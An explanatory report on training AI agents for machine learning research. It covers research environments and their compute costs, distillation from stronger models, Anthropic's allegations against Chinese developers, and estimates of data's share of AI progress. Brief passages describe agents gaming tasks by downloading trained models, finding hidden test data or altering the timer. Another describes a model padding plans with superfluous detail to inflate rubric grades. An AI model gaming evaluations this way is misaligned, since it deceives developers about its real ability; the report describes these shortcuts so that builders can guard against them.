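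Researchers first built machine learning research tasks to test agents. RE-Bench, released by the evaluation organisation METR in 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. OpenAI's MLE-bench, from the same year, uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published machine learning papers. MLE-Dojo extends MLE-bench, and MLGym combines a set of research tasks with the software for attempting them. Both can also be used to train agents.

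### What such an environment contains

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) defines a research task as instructions, training and development data, and a fixed amount of time. An environment for reinforcement learning usually adds starting code and a hidden evaluation. In an invented example, the agent receives a script that trains a small language model on one processor in 30 minutes and reaches a loss of 3.50. Its task is to reach the lowest possible loss in the same time. It can edit and run the script and see the loss on development data. The grader then runs the final script from the beginning on a separate machine, stops it after 30 minutes, and measures the loss on text the agent could not access.

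The builder has to stop the agent from taking shortcuts such as downloading an already trained model, finding the hidden text in a public dataset, or changing the clock that measures the 30 minutes. Material the model memorized in pre-training is harder to deal with, since people have published winning solutions to many old Kaggle competitions.

Chance also makes grading unreliable. Two runs of the same script start from different random numbers and end at slightly different losses, so a developer that grades on a single run will often reward luck. Suppose the loss typically varies by 0.01 between runs and the agent has found a real improvement of 0.005. To distinguish that improvement from luck with reasonable confidence, the grader would need about 32 runs each of the old script and the new one. It could reuse the old script's runs for every attempt, but the new script's runs would take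 16 processor-hours each time.

In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), Cai, Saeidi and Behl had GPT-5 build complete research environments without human help:

1. GPT-5 listed 1,000 research topics, such as finding anomalies in tables of data.
2. For each topic it proposed a task and a dataset, and the pipeline searched for a matching real dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. This left 914 topics.
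3. GPT-5 wrote the starting code, a baseline solution and an evaluation script.
4. GPT-5 attempted the task. If the attempt crashed or returned no usable score, GPT-5 either repaired the code or rewrote it from scratch. The pipeline discarded tasks that kept failing, and 555 remained.

The last step checks that an environment runs, but not that it measures anything worthwhile. In up to 256 further attempts per task, GPT-5 beat the baseline at least once on 360 of the 555 tasks and never produced a valid solution on 72.

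Cai, Saeidi and Behl then trained Qwen3 models to imitate about 17,000 of GPT-5's better attempts. The 14B model's score on MLGym rose from 0.93 to 0.98, and the 8B model's from 0.89 to 0.97. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with MLGym's software, which the generated tasks also used. MLAgentBench, an older set of research tasks, is a better test of transfer because its code and graders are different. The 14B model's score on it rose from 0.13 to 0.42. The scores varied a lot across three repeats, but the average rose for all three model sizes. However, this method relied on having a much stronger model to imitate, which a leading developer does not have.

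### The cost of long attempts

Reinforcement learning would remove the need for a teacher, but the model then has to make a great many attempts of its own. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research tasks and wants 64 attempts at each. If each attempt runs experiments for 8 hours on 8 processors, then:

1,000 tasks × 64 attempts × 8 hours × 8 processors = 4,096,000 processor-hours

At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs about $8.2 million, or $8,192 per task. The cost per task is 3.4 times Mechanize's estimate for an ordinary task, and it excludes the computing power for running and updating the model itself.

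A leading developer can afford even 100,000 such tasks, which would cost about $820 million, or around 4% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Few universities could pay for even a thousand, which helps explain why published experiments use small models and short tasks.

Extra money is less useful for shortening the training time. Reinforcement learning alternates between making attempts and updating the model, and the attempts should come from a recent version. If the developer splits the 1,000 tasks into 50 batches of 20, each batch occupies 10,240 processors for 8 hours, and the 50 updates take almost 17 days. Running all 1,000 tasks at once would take only 8 hours, but it would need 512,000 processors and produce a single update.

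Updating the model whenever any attempt finishes avoids the wait, but it favours quick work. If processors spend equal time on one-minute and ten-minute programs, they finish ten times as many of the fast ones, which therefore have ten times as much influence on training. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) reports this effect in a small Qwen model. In a Kaggle competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeed, the model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second, although slower methods did better. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. The model then found slower and better methods, but it still drifted towards fast ones during training.

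They trained the 3B model separately on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions, which took one to three days on eight processors per competition. Its best solutions scored on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model that received no training on the tasks. The comparison favors the small model because the researchers had picked competitions on which it could already produce a valid solution, and the grader that supplied its rewards also supplied the final scores. They did not test whether practice in one competition helped with another, so the experiment is evidence that a model can improve at a research problem by training on it for days, but not that it becomes better at research in general.

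### Smaller datasets

A developer can also make the experiments smaller. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta started from 60 MLE-bench competitions, which average about 4 million data points each, and had AI agents invent new competitions with 50 to 200 data points. They used new competitions because deleting most of the original data would have changed the test sets and made comparison with the human leaderboards meaningless.

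In one task, a program draws artificial pictures of roads, measures how many pixels lie on an edge, and uses that number plus random noise to set how severe the damage is. The model being trained must predict the severity from the pictures. The agents also run a few standard methods on each task to set score thresholds. The model earns part of the reward for a working submission and more for each threshold it passes. Because the data is new, no one can have published the solution.

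The average running time of a program fell from 196 seconds to 14. The table applies this reduction to the earlier calculation, assuming one processor and Zhou and colleagues' limit of 20 steps per attempt.

| One attempt | Processor-hours for 64,000 attempts | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours on 8 processors | 4.1 million | $8.2 million |
| 20 programs of 196 seconds | 70,000 | $140,000 |
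| 20 programs of 14 seconds | 5,100 | $10,000 |

Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 848 generated tasks and tested them on 22 real competitions that had not been used to generate those tasks. After training, the 8B model would have won medals in five competitions, up from three, the 14B model in five, up from four, and the 30B model in six, up from three. The paper reports the 30B model's improvement as 100.7%, which amounts to three more competitions. On 62 further competitions from MLE-Dojo, the 30B model's score against human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 with one scaffold (the software that runs the model's code and shows it the results) and from 26.0 to 28.7 with another. When a copy of the model was instead trained to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 original competitions, its score with the first scaffold fell from 29.1 to 7.3.

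Some of what a model learns on toy datasets carries over to full-sized ones, at least within Kaggle-style work. But small experiments can mislead. A large neural network may predict worse than a simple formula when both are fitted to 150 data points, and much better when they are fitted to a million. A test set of 50 examples measures an accuracy of 80% only to within about 11 percentage points, so a real improvement of three points will often look like a loss. This matters more for research on frontier models than for Kaggle, because many training methods that help a small model make no difference to a large one, and a model that learned to do research only from small experiments would have no way to tell which methods those are.

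### Single steps and predicted results

Other methods keep the full-sized task but run fewer experiments. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on one step at a time. Each time the model runs a program, the system saves the code, the result and the history as a new starting point, where the model can later practise fixing an error or improving a score. To choose among starting points, the system rates each one by multiplying the spread of its recent rewards by the gap between their average and the maximum reward of 1. If half the attempts from a starting point earn 0.2 and half earn 0.6, the spread is 0.2 and the average is 0.4, so its rating is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If every attempt earns the same reward, the rating is 0.

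With this method, a 30B model's medal rate on the easier part of MLE-bench rose from about 27% to 52%. However, the method rewards each step for the score it produces immediately, so training does little to encourage experiments that only show why something isn't working. Good researchers spend much of their time on such experiments, and a medal rate may not reveal that a model neglects them.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, replaced most runs with predictions. An untrained copy of the model reads each program and predicts its score. For about 10% of the groups of attempts, the system also runs the programs. It uses the real scores to correct systematic errors in the predictions, and gives real results more weight when the predictions are unreliable. The researchers trained on one set of MLE-Dojo competitions and tested on others,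 and on DSBench, a separate set of data science tasks. The table gives the 9B model's average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Source of the rewards | GPU-hours | Unseen MLE-Dojo tasks | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Running every program | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and about 10% real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

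Predictions alone produced most of the gain, and adding a few real runs produced the rest. The lead of two or three points over running everything is surprising and could be chance. If the method worked equally well on the 8-hour tasks above, it would cut the $8.2 million to about $0.8 million plus the cost of the predictions.

There is reason to doubt that predicting results with a model would save as many real runs in AI research as in Kaggle competitions. The methods that win Kaggle competitions are well known, so a model that has read about them can often guess how well a program will do. The most important experiments in AI research have results that surprise the people running them, and a model's predictions are likely to be least accurate for those experiments. The correction for prediction errors would then rightly rely on real runs, and most of the saving would disappear.

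### Rubrics from published papers

Models can practise planning experiments without running them, and thousands of papers record how researchers planned theirs. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had models extract a research goal and ten grading criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. Qwen3-30B then wrote plans for these goals without seeing the papers, and a frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against the criteria. Having the criteria makes grading easier than planning, so the model could learn from a grader no stronger than itself.

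Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing the original and trained models' plans for 100 new goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found the trained model's plans more thorough but harder to carry out, and favored the original model's plans on feasibility in 64% of comparisons. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan.

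The skill carried over between fields surprisingly well. A copy trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine learning goals, as graded by three leading models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training teaches what people generally want from a research plan, such as detail and thoroughness. As in other experiments with rubrics, the gains eventually stopped being real. From about step 120, the model's own grades kept rising but a stronger judge's did not, because the plans were filling up with superfluous detail. The researchers used the version from step 100.

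No one carried out any of the plans, so it is unknown whether the preferred ones would have led to better results. The criteria also come from the solution that the researchers behind each source paper happened to choose. For example, one goal asks for a way to improve the instructions that models read before using software tools. One of its criteria is that the plan should work by trial and error, so a plan that solved the problem differently would lose credit. Each goal also starts from a question that produced an accepted paper, and Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to people.

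### What AI companies have that others lack

AI companies are unusually well placed to build environments for AI research because they can copy their own training code and already employ the experts. They don't have to wait for a vendor or persuade a customer. To build an environment for processing insurance claims, by contrast, a developer has to imitate another company's software and find people who know the work.

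The companies also hold records of their own experiments, including the failures that rarely appear in papers. Each record links a change to its result. A task could give the model two past proposals and ask which one lowered the loss more, or show it the results from small models and ask whether the effect held up in a large one. Because the results are already known, grading 64,000 such answers would take no new experiments, compared with 4.1 million processor-hours for the long tasks. Such tasks could teach some of the judgement that small proxy tasks leave out. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, so the company's ordinary work should add many records of where a model's research went wrong and how people corrected it.

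However, these records contain no results for ideas that the staff dismissed or never had. They also cover few large projects, where judgement matters most. If a researcher picks successful large projects 60% of the time, it would take about 100 decisions to distinguish their record from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. A company that makes ten such decisions a year would need ten years of records, and its staff would change in that time. Small decisions are far more common, but being good at choosing a learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) may have little to do with knowing which line of research to start.

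Machine learning research also changes over time. In 2022, a useful environment might have trained an agent to get more out of a fixed number of human preference labels, but by 2026 it would be more useful to train one to find faulty graders in a set of coding tasks. Records of past research are a poor basis for judging a new method until people or models have tried it, and if the method only helps at large scale, that may mean waiting for a full training run. Building new environments is probably easier than testing new methods, since GPT-5 could already produce 555 environments from a list of topics.

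## Learning from a stronger model's outputs instead of from people

The Qwen3 models that learned to do machine learning research from GPT-5's attempts needed no human demonstrations and no reinforcement learning of their own. In this kind of training, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Distillation can replace a large amount of human work where a suitable teacher exists, so its effect on the pace of AI development depends on who has one.

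### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest form, the teacher answers many prompts and the student learns to reproduce the answers, as InstructGPT learned to reproduce its contractors' demonstrations. The student's developer needs only the text of the answers.

A developer with full access to the teacher can also use the probability it gives to each possible next word. In this invented example, both models are completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is":

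| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Score if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 40% | +0.81 |
| Sydney | 8% | 55% | −1.93 |
| Melbourne | 2% | 5% | −0.92 |

A single written answer contains one of these words. The teacher's probabilities contain more information, including that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. Training the student to match them reduces a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

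divergence = sum over all words of teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Here the divergence is about 0.56, and it would be 0 if the probabilities were identical.

In both methods, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) calls this off-policy distillation. But when people use the student, it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. A student that drops a minus sign in a calculation may never have been trained on a teacher's answer that recovers from such a mistake.

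On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it word by word. A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as in the last column of the table. Training then makes "Canberra" more likely and "Sydney" less likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward. This reward is much more detailed than a grader's single verdict, since a 2,000-token attempt gets 2,000 scores. But *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the scores can be unreliable, because even a capable teacher can mislead a student that has already made an error.

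Companies that sell models over the internet don't reveal the models' probabilities, according to Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so competitors usually can't use the methods that need them. A competitor can still copy a model's answers or ask it to grade the student model's work in words.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

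Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT, and on tests of knowledge and ability they closed little of the gap to it except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding copied answers.

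DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 gave a much more favourable result. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the roughly 800,000 examples used in R1's second round of imitation training, most of which R1 had written. It also trained a separate copy of the 32B Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's outputs. The table gives scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

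| Model | Training | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 32B | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 14B | R1's outputs | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | R1's outputs | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | R1's outputs | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the 14B model distilled from R1 beat the 32B model that had learned by trial and error. R1's outputs gave the smaller model solutions it would rarely have reached alone, written out in a form it could learn from. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, and a developer without an existing teacher model would also have to pay to make one.

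Smaller students acquired less of R1's ability, and the gap was largest in science. On GPQA, a science test with four answer choices per question, guessing would score about 25%. The 32B model achieved about 80% of R1's lead over guessing, while the 1.5B model achieved only 19%. The students acquired much more of R1's ability in simpler mathematics, so a developer could judge the same small model a success or a failure depending on the test.

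### How much of the teacher's ability passes over

Experiments in 2026 tried to explain why some student models learn much less than others. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how often small students solved a problem in one attempt and whether they could solve it at least once in many attempts. On-policy distillation raised every student's single-attempt accuracy, but the gains came from problems the student could already solve in some attempts. On every benchmark, single-attempt accuracy after training stayed below the share of problems the student could solve in many attempts before training.

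The range of problems the students could solve hardly grew. For most students, the share of problems solved given many attempts changed by about 10 percentage points or less. It grew somewhat more when the student had first imitated the teacher's written answers, by 13.4 points for a 4B model and 10.3 for a 1.7B one. Training on the teacher's solutions may therefore add something that training on scores of the student's own attempts does not. The students also stayed below the teacher, and the smallest ones fell furthest short.

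A stronger teacher does not necessarily produce a stronger student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two 4B teachers for the same 1.7B student. One was a base model trained with GRPO, and the other was Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B. The student learned more from the GRPO model, although that model did slightly worse on benchmarks. The GRPO model reasoned more like the student, and their predictions overlapped more from the start, so its scores for the student's outputs were more useful.

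*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried four teachers on the same 1.7B base model and found that a teacher's similarity to the student isn't enough either. Some runs improved quickly and then levelled off on difficult tests. The best teacher was more capable than the student but solved problems in a way the student could follow. To predict which teachers would help, the researchers measured whether a teacher's scores separated the student's right answers from its wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites similar results for imitation, where small students did better with short explanations from smaller teachers than with long ones from larger teachers.

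All these students are small, so distilling into a model nearly as large as its teacher may be easier for a company than these results indicate. But the results do suggest that access to the best model would not by itself give a competitor most of that model's abilities.

It is less clear whether students can exceed their teachers. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from versions of Opus inside Anthropic. Those versions may have been better than the Opus that customers could use, so Sonnet may not have beaten its actual teacher. A student can do better than its teacher usually does if the developer has a way to identify the teacher's bad answers and discards them before training.

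### Alleged copying by Chinese developers

Companies behind the frontier have the most to gain from distillation, because other companies have already built their teachers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it allegedly sought |
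|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The alleged grading could affect demand for human work because it would have used Claude in place of a reward model. Anthropic also says that such campaigns may aim to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks. A follower can therefore copy tasks and judgements as well as answers.

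If a person took only ten minutes to produce the equivalent of one exchange, MiniMax's 13 million would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year of full-time work from nearly 1,100 people, and would cost $195 million at $90 an hour. No company would commission all of this work, since many of the exchanges probably repeat one another, but the estimate shows why copying is attractive.

In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that the text from Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges amounts to 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for imitation. He considers DeepSeek's alleged use too small to have mattered much and doubts that distillation was crucial for any of the three companies. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse,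 so using the text to improve a model requires its own research.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The dispute returned in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its new architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised the release but accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Outside researchers also said that evidence for the American claims was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

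In September Anthropic made larger allegations, attributing more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic said that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and used the answers for training. It also alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

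Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of large-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

Anthropic's evidence comes largely from its own account records, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the allegations to argue for restricting chip sales to China. But Huang's denial does not rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on millions of Claude's answers, since K3 could still owe most of its strength to a new architecture. The number of exchanges indicates how much text a company may have collected, but measuring how much that text helped would require comparing models trained with and without it.

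### Why the lag behind the frontier is a poor measure

How closely followers keep up with leading models might indicate how much distillation helps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an April essay, finds that Chinese and open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant margin on its index of benchmark scores. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that, ten weeks later, K3 rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks. Amodei's estimate and K3's results are hard to compare, because K3 could be close on general benchmarks but further behind in cyberattacks.

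The April essay estimates that distillation could let a company reach broad, near-frontier abilities with several times less computing power. The evidence for this is weak. Distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, but cut it by orders of magnitude for a given MATH score. Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some other tests.

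Suppose distillation multiplies a follower's effective compute by four. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would then lag the leader by as much as a company that had four tenths and copied nothing, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the lag alone.

Other influences on the lag are just as hard to separate. Followers learn from published methods and from researchers who change jobs, and leaders learn from followers' open models. Chinese companies may rent or smuggle chips that outsiders don't count. They may also concentrate on popular benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Even a follower that copies a model will lag, because it cannot start until it gets access to the model and then needs time to train. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours,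 but training on the answers would have taken much longer.

Epoch AI and Lambert argue that followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning. A model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them uses most of the compute. Followers must therefore obtain environments, which is consistent with the reported Chinese purchases of environments from American vendors.

### What replaces a teacher at the frontier

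The developer of the strongest model in a field has no stronger model to copy, but it can still use its large models to train smaller ones. Anthropic says frontier companies do this routinely. GPT-5-mini and similar models are made this way. This kind of distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to use but does not improve the best model.

A developer can also train several copies of one model as specialists, using reinforcement learning on a different field for each, such as code, science or office work, and then have a single student learn from all of them. When the student attempts a coding task, the coding specialist scores the words it produces. Xiaomi used specialist teachers like these for MiMo-V2.6. Because the specialists began as copies of the same model, their ways of reasoning should suit the student. The student may end up better overall than any one specialist, but each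 specialist still needs tasks and graders, or demonstrations, in its own field.

In self-distillation, a model teaches itself using information it will not have later. The survey of on-policy distillation describes how one copy sees the worked solution to a geometry problem and scores the words that another copy writes without seeing the solution. The extra knowledge comes from the solution, which a person or program had to produce.

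A model that isn't given a solution can make up for it by spending more computing power on the problem. The model makes many attempts, the developer keeps the good ones, and the model learns to produce answers like them in a single attempt. The improved model then repeats the process on harder problems. Transformer describes this approach for mathematics, where an AI system can write many problems and keep only the examples whose answers prove correct.

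### Why self-imitation needs a check

How fast such a loop improves the model depends on the check that decides which answers to keep. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the kept answers in exactly the proportions in which they appear. Then, in each round:

new odds of a right answer = old odds × (share of right answers kept / share of wrong answers kept)

A model that is right 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the check keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the odds triple to 0.75, a success rate of 43%. The table continues the calculation and adds two worse checks.

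| Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Before training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |

A mediocre check is enough for rapid progress if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both equally often, training only reinforces what the model already does, however many attempts it makes. This fits Meta's experience with its largest Llama 3 model, which did not benefit from training on its own output until Meta added tests. The last row could describe a judge that gives confident answers higher scores when the model is most confident about its mistakes.

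The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the check stays equally accurate. Suppose instead that 20% of the answers are right, 5% contain a mistake that the check never detects, and the check rejects the other 75%. After one round, 80% of the answers are right and 20% contain the undetected mistake. More rounds change nothing because the check now accepts everything the model writes.

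Treating the model's most common answer as correct avoids using a grader but has a similar weakness. If 16 attempts at a question produce the same wrong answer seven times, the right answer five times and other wrong answers four times, this method selects the wrong answer and training makes it more common. The method helps only on questions where the right answer is already the most common.

A model that judges its own answers can sometimes become a better judge as it trains. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, note that a better reasoning model also understands rubrics better, so it can give more accurate rewards in the next round. But the same misunderstanding can affect both its answers and its judging, as in DeepSeek's generated environments, and then an outside check, such as a test or an expert, has to reveal it.

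As in RLVR, the model must also solve each problem at least occasionally. A leading developer therefore needs suitable tasks and trustworthy graders for self-imitation, much as it does for RLVR.

### Unequal savings for leaders and followers

A developer that trains a weaker model on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of the tasks, rubrics and corrections used to train Claude, without paying for them. The developer of the strongest model can't save money this way, because no model's answers yet show the next ability it wants. Distillation can therefore sharply reduce the industry's spending on human data per model while leaving the cost of developing abilities that no model has yet almost unchanged.

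Leading companies could limit the saving by keeping their best models private or selling access only to selected customers. That protection may be imperfect, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, the most capable it had. The saving also shrinks as a follower catches up, because the follower has less left to learn from the stronger model. A company that caught up would need its own supply of new tasks and reliable checks to improve further.

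## Estimates of how much past progress came from better data

For years, developers have paid people to make training data, so past progress might indicate how much that work contributes. Researchers have often estimated how fast AI software improves, but the usual measure combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better data, and few studies have tried to separate the two.

### One measure for algorithms and data

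Software progress means needing less training compute to get the same result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques as software progress. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 units of compute to train a model that scores 60% on a test, and a year later needs only 100. The compute-equivalent gain is 10×, but an outsider who sees only the two models cannot tell how much of it came from better data. If a new algorithm halved the compute and better data cut it by a further factor of five, the two gains multiply, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale. Data's share is then log 5 / log 10, or about 70%.

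Estimates also depend on the test used to measure progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the most widely used estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. It measures performance by loss on ordinary text. Training on a tax lawyer's worked examples could greatly improve a model's tax advice while barely changing its loss on web pages. Benchmarks capture more of this kind of improvement, but developers can also choose training data to suit the benchmarks.

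Benchmark-based estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly gains of between 2× and 400×, with a median of about 10×, and called the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave 16× or 60×, depending on the calculation. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guessed 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. None of the estimates in the review fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

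### Gains that grow with compute

New algorithms alone can hardly explain a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold improvement, yet Ho notes that their designs are not so different. The review suggests that data may have improved, or that a few algorithms may save more compute as training runs get larger.

The main evidence for the second explanation comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. At this scale, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 in total. These innovations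 included the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

But the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the compute a typical notable model used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 352× to the Transformer, 3.7× to a better balance between model size and amount of text, and 2.6× to everything else they counted. Together these account for about 3,360× and leave a gap of 6.5×.

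The study compared no datasets, so it did not measure how much of the gap came from data. It lists other possible causes, including many small innovations and errors in the extrapolation. If data accounted for the whole gap, its share would be 19% on the logarithmic scale. In an online discussion of the paper's first version, which had a gap of 3.2×, one of the co-authors wrote that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, or that data explains improvements in what models can do.

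Those errors could easily be larger than the gap. A 25% change in the estimated difference between how Transformers and LSTMs scale moves the total from 3,360× to as little as 485× or as much as 36,000×. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study that found 7× at a similar amount of compute. Using 7× would shrink the gap to about 1.9×. The 22,000× figure also refers to loss, so it would include little of the benefit of expert demonstrations.

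### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In the August 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now does. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to datasets that are larger and much closer to the tasks people care about. Millidge draws on experience in the field and admits that the essay offers no detailed evidence, but proposes testing the claim by training an old and a new model recipe on old and new data with the same compute.

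Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran an experiment of this kind, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained small models on the combinations of recipe and dataset. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

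The newest dataset cut the compute needed by 12.0× compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by 3.7×. Using both together cut it by only about 15×. If the gains were independent, they would have multiplied to 44×, and data's share would have been about two thirds on a log scale. Because they overlap, data's share depends on which improves first, although data contributed at least as much as the recipe in either order. If the recipe improves first, better data adds about 4×, or roughly half of the total. If the data improves first, it contributes 12×, or about 90%.

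This may not hold for large models. Patel and Han point out that careful selection helps small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. It keeps about the top 3% of documents in small runs, but the top 10% or 30%, depending on the collection, in runs about a third the size of GPT-3's. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit their experiment could not measure.

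The result also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of programming or law might have favoured the Pile.

### Attempts to explain cheaper copies of GPT-2

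In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) disputes the high estimates of algorithmic progress. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, argues that apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have increased efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes accepts that better data has improved the best models but gives no overall figure for its effect on efficiency.

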